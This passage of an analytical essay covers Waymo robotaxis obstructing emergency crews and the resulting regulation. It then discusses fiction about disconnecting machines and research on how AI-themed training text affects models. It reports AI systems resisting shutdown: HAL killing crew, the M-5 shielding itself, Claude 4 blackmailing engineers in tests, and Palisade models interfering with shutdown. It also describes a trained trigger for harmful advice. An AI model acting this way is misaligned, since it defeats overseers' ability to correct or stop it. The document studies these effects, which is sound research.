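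The emergency services had less success than these percentages suggest. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered them, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. San Francisco reported in its own filing that 911 dispatchers also faced long waits and slow responses. Waymo declined to speculate about the responders' experience, but said it knew of two cars that responders had disengaged and moved by hand.

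Passengers could get out or contact support through the screen or the app, but neither moved the car. Waymo tells riders in a stranded car to stay seated with their belts on and to use their judgement about leaving.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so that they ask for help less often. This should keep traffic moving, but humans check fewer of the cars' decisions at dark junctions as a result. The old arrangement gave people more control in principle, but there were too few of them to exercise it when requests surged.

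### What an officer has to do to move a taxi

An officer can drive a stranded Waymo taxi away, but only after calling the company and getting its staff to authorise manual mode. This works better for a single car on a quiet evening than in a citywide power cut, because it takes an officer away from other work and requires someone at Waymo to answer the call.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a public hearing that police and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for driverless cars, Futurism reported. She called this untenable. Waymo replied that its online training had reached about 1,000 of the city's first responders, according to Guessing Headlights' *Confused Waymos Keep Getting in the Way of Emergency Responders*. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, objected that better training still left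 first responders doing the company's work. Waymo says it added manual disengagement by request. An officer needs a way to move a car that is blocking a fire engine, but she should not have to use it often.

In 2025, Atlanta's police adopted six pages of instructions for handling traffic stops and crashes involving Waymo cars and for reaching a person at the company, according to Hoodline's *Atlanta Cops Get Six-Page Playbook For Reining In Waymo Robotaxis* (2026). The document attracted attention in February 2026, after a Waymo car drove into an active emergency response on Cheshire Bridge Road.

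### The ambulance in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in central Austin, Texas. The car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call, which came at 1.58 a.m. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, gave this account to two city committees, and The Austin Chronicle reported it. Four people died in the shooting, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured.

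The ambulance crew took another route, which they could do without anyone's permission. Police said the blockage had no serious consequences, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That was partly luck, since another route was available. A spokesperson for the ambulance service said its crews were trained to deal with stopped driverless cars, but training doesn't guarantee that they can do so fast enough when people are bleeding a few streets away. Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called blocking an ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure".

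The article also noted that half of Waymo's remote staff work in Arizona or Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Staff in any of these places may not know about an emergency a few blocks from the car. The car had presumably met the narrow aim of a minimal risk condition, since it was standing still and had hit nothing.

### Police signals and closed freeway lanes

Police officers often stop traffic without touching a vehicle. In a traffic break, which they use on Californian freeways, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while a crew clears the road ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because a police car was swerving in front of him.

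On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280. It briefly used the shoulder, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports the Highway Patrol's account that several officers had to block the taxi with their cars before it stayed back with the other traffic, and that the patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident. The officers' flashing lights and slow driving should have been enough. When they failed, the officers could still hold the taxi back, but they had to put their own cars in its way.

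The incident became part of a longer sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | A Waymo car has a collision after losing sight of an officer directing traffic |
| Mid-September | Waymo begins installing an update for junctions where people direct traffic |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents involve Waymo cars and closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
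| 6 November | A car tries to pass the traffic break; Waymo completes the September update |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents occur |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo says it has restricted freeway driving in its other markets |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that the order covers both passenger service and driverless testing. The agency issued the order six days after the Burlingame incident, and three more closed-lane incidents happened in the meantime. The order could not have helped the officers on Interstate 280, but it applied to every driverless Waymo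 in the state, so nobody had to find and block each car.

According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV also noted that the November incidents followed corrective action after similar ones in May. Waymo's June recall had already replaced the software. The same report describes a couple whose taxi drove through a construction zone in May while police chased it. One passenger, Elliot Slade, remembered the car speeding up and thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and pulled into a residential area. Nobody was in the driver's seat, and the software did not respond to the police's attempts to signal it as a driver would.

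Waymo said none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. It also temporarily restricted freeway driving elsewhere while continuing service on ordinary streets, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The restriction is also its interim remedy for the first recall. By the end of November, Waymo had no software fix for the closed lanes. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

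### An instruction that lapsed when the officer disappeared

The second recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's account of the May collision, in which an officer signalled the taxi to stop and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

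The officer's raised hand overrode the taxi only until the taxi could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would normally remember the signal and wait for another. The captain's trim inputs on flight 302 similarly lapsed when he released the switches.

Software can store an instruction too, but it needs a rule for when the instruction ends. If the car waits for the same officer to wave it on, it may remain at the junction after the officer has left. If it discards the instruction too soon, it repeats the May collision. Other drivers' movements may help, since a line of cars setting off suggests that the officer has released them. But those drivers could also be responding to a signal for another lane. Hogan adds that the person waving may not be a police officer.

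Waymo finished updating its fleet about six months after the collision. The recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, which Waymo had already updated when it filed the recall. According to AutoSpies, the filing came late partly because the company and NHTSA, the federal regulator, had been discussing how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control. Waymo finished the update on the day of the traffic break on Interstate 280. The timing does not prove that the update failed, because a traffic break is not a junction, but it shows how narrow such a fix can be when police have many ways of telling a driver to stop.

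Another example involves school buses, which in much of the United States flash red lights and extend a sign when they stop for children, requiring other drivers to wait. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that Austin's school district had listed 19 cases of Waymo cars driving past stopped buses. Waymo installed a fix in November 2025, but the district recorded at least five more violations. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked in nearly 3,000 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that most of the violations NHTSA had seen came after the fix. A company can quickly update every car once it has written new software, but it may need several attempts to get the behaviour right.

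### Waymo's crash record

According to Waymo figures that BGR quoted in December 2025, the company's cars had 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians. Rivers cites a later company claim of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and their value depends on whether the human drivers covered similar roads in similar conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) independently analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though the number of its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

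This is consistent with the incidents above, because most of them were not crashes. The crash rate does not include a taxi that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes or one that drives between workers without touching anybody, although another car doing the same thing might kill one of them.

The incidents were also rare relative to the amount of driving. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November work out to about one per 260,000 trips. The rate for freeway trips must be higher, because many trips don't use freeways. A low rate may not reassure road crews, because they cannot choose how many driverless taxis pass them.

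If Waymo's safety figures hold on freeways, the ban puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will switch to human drivers, who crash more often. The ban is easier to justify if the cars are much worse than people at recognising construction zones, even if they do well elsewhere. Restricting the cars to streets where they perform well is an alternative to allowing or stopping the whole service.

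### What companies must do for emergency crews

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about what it called a clear pattern of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and classed a vehicle's inability to handle them as a functional insufficiency. It summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month. It also threatened enforcement, but set no test for the cars and no deadline for fixing them.

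California's rules are more specific. The 30-second limit for answering officials and the two-minute limit for directing cars away from an emergency took effect on 1 July 2026. If the 30-second limit had applied during the power cut, it might have shortened the dispatchers' waits, but not the cars' queue for remote assistance. Thirty seconds is also too long when a taxi is trying to pass a traffic break at freeway speed, so the officers on Interstate 280 would still have had to block it.

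The two-minute rule met an early difficulty on 4 July, when Waymo cars sat in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks until, the company said, their batteries died. Tow trucks removed several of them. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* also describes a federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would cover companies' hotlines and their training for emergency crews. The website Live in the Future puts the number of cars at about a dozen and argues that the episode proved the rule unworkable. That goes too far, because the rule requires the company to direct its cars away, and a car surrounded by traffic cannot leave whatever the company tells it. The episode does show that a prompt command has little effect unless the car has room to move and enough charge.

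California's DMV has a more flexible power under rules it adopted in April. It can restrict part of a company's driverless operation, as it did with the freeways, and police can cite the company for its cars' traffic violations. Texas, where the Waymo car blocked the ambulance, can also act against an operator's authorisation. These powers give companies a reason to prevent further incidents, but they don't give an officer at the scene control of the car.

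From July 2028, California's Senate Bill 1246 will require local technicians, who should relieve police and firefighters of some of the work that Carroll complained about. The technicians may tow a car instead of driving it, so this requirement alone does not make a manual override necessary. The code already in force requires access to an override only if the car has one. A taxi without a steering wheel could therefore comply with both rules, and an officer could still have to wait for a tow truck.

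## How fiction has used machines that people try to disconnect

In Isaac Asimov's 1945 short story "Escape!", two engineers, Powell and Donovan, board an experimental spaceship, which takes off before they notice. It has no manual controls, beds or showers, and the only food is canned beans and milk. The Brain, the computer that designed the ship, is still on Earth. Their colleagues there can talk to it and could presumably switch it off, but switching it off might leave the two men stranded in space.

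Stories like this one work as thought experiments. The author decides where the machine's mind is, who can reach it and what would fail without it, and then has characters try to intervene. The table lists these conditions for five stories about disconnection.

| Story | Where the mind is | Who can reach it | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Escape!" (1945) | In a computer on Earth | The company's staff, but not the passengers | The passengers' journey home |
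| *2001* (1968) | In a room of modules aboard the ship | Any astronaut who is inside the ship | The ship and the crew's life support |
| *2010* (novel 1982, film 1984) | In the same modules | Its designer and the visiting crew | An engine burn that the crew needs to get home |
| "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) | In a unit in the ship's engineering section | The engineers, until it puts up a force field | Steering, weapons and engines |
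| *WALL-E* (2008) | In an autopilot on the bridge | The captain | The ship's course and its passengers |

Powell and Donovan survive because of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. The ship's jump through hyperspace briefly kills everyone aboard, and a rival company's computer had destroyed itself working on the same problem. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin therefore told the Brain not to worry too much about deaths. It could then finish the design and bring the men back alive, but the strain made it childish, and the missing controls and the beans were practical jokes. The humans had intervened before the flight, by loosening a safeguard without knowing what the Brain would do next.

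### Disconnecting HAL

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer called HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three others are hibernating. HAL predicts that a part will fail, but the part turns out to be sound. Bowman and Poole then shut themselves in a pod to talk without HAL hearing. They agree to put the part back, and to disconnect HAL if the part does not fail.

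Bowman sees that disconnecting HAL will be tricky. The crew would have to cut off HAL's higher functions while leaving on the automatic systems that keep the ship running, and computers on Earth would have to take over the rest. The pilots of flight 302 faced a similar problem with their cutout switches.

HAL reads the astronauts' lips through the pod's window. It kills Poole while he is outside the ship, turns off the life support of the three hibernating men, and will not let Bowman back in. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* quotes the exchange in which HAL tells Bowman that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and cannot allow that to happen.

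Two features of the ship let Bowman disconnect HAL. An emergency airlock opens from outside without HAL's help, so Bowman can get in. HAL's higher functions also sit in separate modules, which Bowman pulls out one at a time while HAL pleads with him, slows down and finally sings "Daisy Bell". Removing the modules shuts the AI down but leaves the ship habitable. If the designers had put the air supply and HAL's reasoning in the same modules, Bowman would have had to choose between keeping his air and shutting HAL down.

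Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, gives HAL a further reason to resist. HAL has never slept, so it does not know that one can wake up again and thinks disconnection is death. This turns out to be wrong when its designer, Dr Chandra, restarts it in the sequel. Clarke also explains that HAL kills so that it will no longer have to lie to the crew. Its makers built it to report information accurately, but its orders then required it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole.

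In *2010*, another crew reaches the abandoned Discovery. HAL has killed four people, so before Chandra restarts it, an engineer secretly fits a remote-controlled cut-off to its power supply as a precaution. The crew soon have to leave in a hurry, and they need HAL to fire Discovery's engines even though HAL will be destroyed as a result. The cut-off can't help them with this, because it can only stop HAL from acting. In the film, the crew at first lie to HAL about the danger, but it carries out the burn after Chandra decides to trust it and tells it the truth.

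### Whether Bowman was right

HAL's critics and defenders disagree about who was at fault. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Dennett (1996) asked whether a computer could have *mens rea*, the guilty mind that the law requires for murder. He called the chess computer Deep Blue an "intentional system", meaning that people can predict and explain its moves by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He thought this was not quite enough for guilt, but he found it hard to say what was missing, because a machine that only plays chess has no opportunity to do anything blameworthy. HAL has many such opportunities, since it controls airlocks and life support.

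David Stork, who edited the book in which the essay appeared, wrote that Dennett dealt with both murder by computers and the "murder" of computers. If HAL has enough of a mind to be guilty, taking that mind apart also needs a justification. Clarke's sequel at least partly takes HAL's side. The novel blames Heywood Floyd, the official whose orders required the secrecy, while the film moves the blame to the White House.

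Bowman's action is easy to defend whether or not HAL is to blame. By the time he reaches the modules, HAL has killed the rest of the crew and tried to kill him, and is too dangerous to leave running. The astronauts' earlier conversation in the pod is harder to judge, because they are considering removing a system that runs the whole ship and their only evidence against it is one wrong prediction. Their plan to test the prediction first was reasonable, but they made a mistake in letting HAL find out about it.

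### The M-5 and the captain's switch

*2001* reached cinemas in April 1968. A month earlier, on 8 March, American television had broadcast "The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode written by D. C. Fontana from a story by Laurence N. Wolfe, according to *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010). In the episode, the starship Enterprise joins war games with a skeleton crew to test whether a new computer, the M-5, can run the ship.

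According to TV Tropes, the M-5's inventor, Richard Daystrom, fits a cut-off switch to Captain James Kirk's chair so that Kirk can return the ship to manual control. The M-5 then destroys an unmanned freighter that is not part of the exercise, and the switch does not work. Manual override also fails in the plot summary from Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer*. The crew go to the engineering section to disconnect the M-5, but it has surrounded itself with a force field. When a crewman tries to cut it off from the engines, the M-5 kills him and begins to draw power directly from the engines.

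The switch on Kirk's chair only sends the M-5 a request to release control, although it looks independent of the computer. The red button for Palisade Research's robot dog had a similar weakness. The M-5 also draws power directly from the engines, which prevents the crew from cutting off its supply.

The M-5 then attacks other ships with people aboard. Kirk asks it why it must survive, and it answers that it has to protect people from dying in space and in other dangerous work. Omohundro later described this kind of reasoning in machines with goals generally. Kirk persuades it that it has committed murder. According to Trekipedia's *The Ultimate Computer*, it then lowers the ship's shields, condemning itself to death, and two officers disconnect it.

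The Enterprise is now under human control but has no shields, and a fleet is about to attack it. Kirk leaves the ship looking helpless, and the fleet's commander, Wesley, calls off the attack. The disconnection succeeds only because Wesley correctly guesses, from outside the ship, what its silence means. The San Francisco police officer who saw a Cruise taxi pull away from him had to make a similar guess, because he could not see who controlled the car.

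Critics disagree about whether the crew have disconnected a mere machine or something like a person. The essay *Star Trek (1966-69)* calls the episode a "humanist critique of computing" and contrasts the M-5 with HAL, because the writers never treat the M-5 as a person. Under this reading, any antisocial behaviour is the fault of the humans who built the machine, in this case Daystrom, who copied part of his own mind into it. Trekipedia instead says Kirk deals with the M-5 as he would with "an errant child".

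Disconnecting the M-5 needs no special justification if it is faulty equipment, but if it is a guilty child, Kirk has talked it into accepting a death sentence. The ending fits the second reading better than the essay allows, since an argument about murder would have no effect on a machine without something like a conscience. On either reading, the M-5 has to be disconnected because hundreds of people on the other ships are in danger.

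### The autopilot in *WALL-E*

In Pixar's *WALL-E*, the spaceship Axiom has a working switch for turning off its autopilot, AUTO. AUTO is shaped like a ship's wheel with a single red eye, a reference to HAL. The ship carries the descendants of people who left a polluted Earth 700 years earlier. When a living plant shows that Earth can support life again, the captain wants to go home, but AUTO will not allow it because a company executive had secretly ordered the autopilots never to return.

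AUTO locks the captain in his quarters and later fights him on the bridge. It can't disable the manual switch through software, so it physically keeps him away from it. The captain has spent his life in a hovering chair, and the outcome depends on whether he can stand up and reach the switch. When he moves it to manual, this both shuts AUTO down and gives him control of the ship.

Throughout WALL-E, AUTO obeys a human order. The man who gave the order has been dead for centuries, the facts behind it have changed, and the person now in charge disagrees with it. Corrigibility towards its creators can't guide AUTO, because the Axiom's creators are gone. The film takes the captain's side, though he proposes to land thousands of people who can barely walk on a planet with one known plant. Someone who gave more weight to the passengers' safety could defend AUTO's caution, but not its secrecy or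 violence.

The takeover is wish-fulfilment. A captain who has never steered the ship rights it within seconds, while drivers in a simulator took much longer just to steady a car.

### Taking the mind out of the machine

In Asimov's "Sally" (1953), a businessman named Gellhorn wants to take the artificial brains, called positronic motors, out of 51 retired cars and sell them in new bodies. Jake Folkers, who looks after the cars, refuses, so Gellhorn comes back with armed men and takes him hostage on a bus. The cars pursue the bus, which also has an artificial brain. The bus opens its door for Folkers and drives off with Gellhorn still inside. Gellhorn is found dead the next day, with tyre marks on his body.

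Gellhorn would remove the cars' minds without destroying them, so the case against him depends on whether the cars care about their bodies. If they don't, he is stealing valuable parts, but if Sally and the others have grown attached to their bodies and their home, he is closer to a kidnapper. Folkers believes they are attached, and the reader sees everything from his point of view. Yet the bus kills Gellhorn after Folkers has escaped, when nobody needs rescuing. At the end of the story, Folkers is uneasy around the cars he loves because he now knows they can communicate and kill.

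The television series *Knight Rider* (1982–86) has a talking car, KITT, built to protect human life, and an earlier prototype, KARR, that puts its own preservation first. In the episode "Trust Doesn't Rust", KARR's makers have switched it off and put it in storage, but two thieves switch it on again. Switching a machine off without removing it works only while the right people control the switch. The hero, Michael Knight, finally defeats KARR by driving KITT straight at it, because he can predict that KARR will swerve to save itself. KARR swerves and goes over a cliff.

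In the 1991 film *Knight Rider 2000*, KITT's owners have taken it apart. Michael recovers its processor and installs it in his 1957 Chevrolet, where KITT has the same personality and dislikes its new car. A surgeon has put one of its memory chips into the brain of a wounded police officer. KITT's mind is a set of parts that can be moved from one body to another, much as ROBOpilot can be moved between aircraft. But unlike software shared by a fleet of taxis, there is only one KITT, so whoever has the parts has KITT.

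Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang* (1969) has a human being in the role that a machine plays in the other stories. Helva was born with severe physical disabilities, and doctors sealed her in a metal shell and connected her brain to a spaceship. She steers it, sees through its sensors and thinks of it as her body. Taking her out would be a removal, under the terms used for a taxi or a Cessna, but it would also take away all her senses at once. In one of the stories, a kidnapper disconnects Helva and other people like her from their ships, and some of them lose their minds. Helva persuades him to connect her to sound equipment so that she can sing, then overpowers him with the volume.

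Whether a mechanic should disconnect Helva depends on her consent, so an engineering manual can't settle the question. She owes the authorities for her shell and training, and has to work for them until she has paid off the debt. They own the ship, but she is a person and the ship has become her body, so their right to take it back conflicts with her right to it. In "Sally", Folkers claims a similar right for his cars, and he and Gellhorn disagree about whether cars can have such a right at all.

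### What an invented outcome can show

Stories are good at exposing unchecked assumptions. "The Ultimate Computer" exposes the assumption that a switch on the captain's chair is independent of the computer, and *WALL-E* exposes the assumption that telling a machine to obey humans settles which human it should obey. An engineer can take either point seriously without believing the rest of the plot.

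The author chooses how the plot ends, and Kubrick and Clarke could have made *2001* about a machine whose refusal saves lives. In early drafts, machines refused orders for very different reasons. In one, the designer of a robot named Socrates tells it to turn off the oxygen of two hibernating men, as a demonstration, and it refuses because of Asimov's First Law. In another, the ship's computer, then named Athena, will not let Bowman leave the ship unattended to fetch a lost antenna, and he has to change its program while the antenna drifts further away.

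Writers also had to think about their audience. If HAL had not resisted being disconnected, the film would have lost its most famous scenes. Switches therefore fail in stories far more often than they work, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often a real machine would resist. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) goes further and argues that stories about machines with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

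### Science fiction as a test for AI models

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used such stories as data in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical or unethical decision, and it produced 824 titles, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. The model then described each important decision from memory and added good and bad alternatives, which gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. It also wrote rules to prevent the bad decisions, and the researchers combined these into "constitutions", lists of principles for a model to apply.

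The question about HAL is set after Poole's death, when Bowman is outside the ship and asking to come in. The possible answers include opening the airlock and explaining the secret mission, refusing and cutting off communication, and inventing a malfunction as an excuse.

Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 questions from six works: *2001*, *WALL-E*, *The Terminator*, the play *R.U.R.*, Asimov's story "Runaround" and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The main results use the 189 answers on which the raters fully agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each answer, first under normal instructions and then under a hostile one to swap good and bad.

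| Who decided | Agreement with the raters | With good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Random guessing | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini alone | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, amended once by a model | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

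Sermanet and colleagues conclude that current models are much better aligned with human values than fictional machines are. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a fictional machine is scored on the one thing it did, while Gemini is scored on its judgement of every answer on the list. The fictional figure of 21.2 per cent also rests on very few decisions. With at most one decision per question, it is consistent with 7 acceptable decisions out of 33. A low score was almost certain, because four of the six works are famous for machines that kill people or might do so.

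Constitutions may have improved the results partly by changing the wording of the task. With a constitution, Gemini had to judge whether an answer broke a rule rather than whether it was desirable, and the researchers admit that this is usually easier. The long constitution held up best against the hostile instruction, but its roughly 309,000 characters would slow down a robot that had to read them before acting.

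Gemini's training data probably also included writing about these stories, and anybody who knows *2001* knows that HAL should open the door. But a model can give the right answer without acting on it. Some of the models in Palisade's maths test interfered with the shutdown, though they could surely have explained why an AI should accept it. The benchmark therefore does little to support the researchers' suggestion that a broadly intelligent machine is unlikely to misunderstand its instructions in a catastrophic way.

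The benchmark is more useful as a rough survey of plots. A language model labelled the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common reason was misinterpreted directives, at 14.8 per cent, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6 per cent and conflicting goals at 11.9 per cent. Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1 per cent. The exact shares are unreliable because the model labelled the plots from memory. The low rank of self-preservation is plausible, though, because even HAL and the M-5 want to keep running partly to serve another goal.

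### Whether stories change how AI models behave

Language models learn from text that includes the plots of *2001* and *The Terminator* and many discussions of them. *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*, by the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, warns that training a model on predictions that powerful AI will have bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals. Turner has also called the idea "pretty hypothetical", as quoted in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

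Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most material about AI filtered out, including passages about villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1 per cent invented documents added, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, some of which involved avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

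| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected these models. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker than the evidence that good ones help, because adding bad examples made no difference in scenarios they did not cover. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent doesn't suggest a strong leaning towards bad behaviour.

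After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the bad action in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model's earlier training included many examples of it.

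These results don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter removed news and research about AI along with stories, and the invented documents included research papers and lectures as well as science fiction.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in an invented scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go, having most likely learned what to expect of AI characters from science fiction. In support, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing some other character.

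Researchers next trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger set of such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that such stories can help, but something other than a lack of them could have caused the original problem.

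Kutasov and colleagues also place much of the blame on gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not prepare the model to act with tools. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, with no fiction, also reduced misbehaviour. The Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* is therefore stronger than the research supports. Anthropic's statement, quoted in the article, refers more broadly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

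Stories can affect a model's behaviour even when their characters are not machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, somebody insults a helpful adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite.

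Models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled them. In one test, helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows, and the trained model mostly talked about bees. If this also holds for the books and film scripts in ordinary training data, HAL may be a worse influence than the Terminator. HAL is a courteous, capable assistant that turns on its users when they plan to disconnect it, which is close to the pattern in the 100 stories. *Story Imprinting* did not test this, and a few thousand stories at the end of training may have far more effect than the same stories scattered through billions of pages.

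The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario about AI escaping human control. Some people say such scenarios could come true because models read them, and the group responded in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It accepts that models can imitate stock characters but expects later training to matter more and more, because that training was taking up a growing share of computing power. The group admits that nobody has shown that a larger share of computing power gives training a correspondingly larger influence on a model's values.

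*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) supports the group's view. The researchers trained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter instead of maximising profit, and then on 8,192 examples of dispatching ships. When the charter and profit pointed to the same ship in every example, the model later followed the charter in 90 per cent of the cases where the two conflicted. When just 164 of the examples favoured profit, the figure dropped to 13 per cent, although the model's answers still endorsed the charter when it was asked about it.

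If a few examples can undo the effect of so much text, they may also be able to undo the influence of HAL, and equally that of the good stories. Anthropic found that its improvements survived later training, but that training presumably didn't work against them, so the two positions are compatible. Stories seem to matter most in situations that later training didn't cover, which could include a robot receiving an unfamiliar kind of stop command.

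*Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* proposes a more direct test of fiction's role. Researchers would describe the same situation to a model in dramatic and in plain language, and ask for a realistic prediction of what an AI would do. If the model predicted more misbehaviour in response to the dramatic version, fiction would be influencing answers that are not meant as fiction. Researchers could run a stricter test with a robot. They would keep the wording of the shutdown request the same and change only the training text, removing novels and film scripts about AI but keeping news and research.
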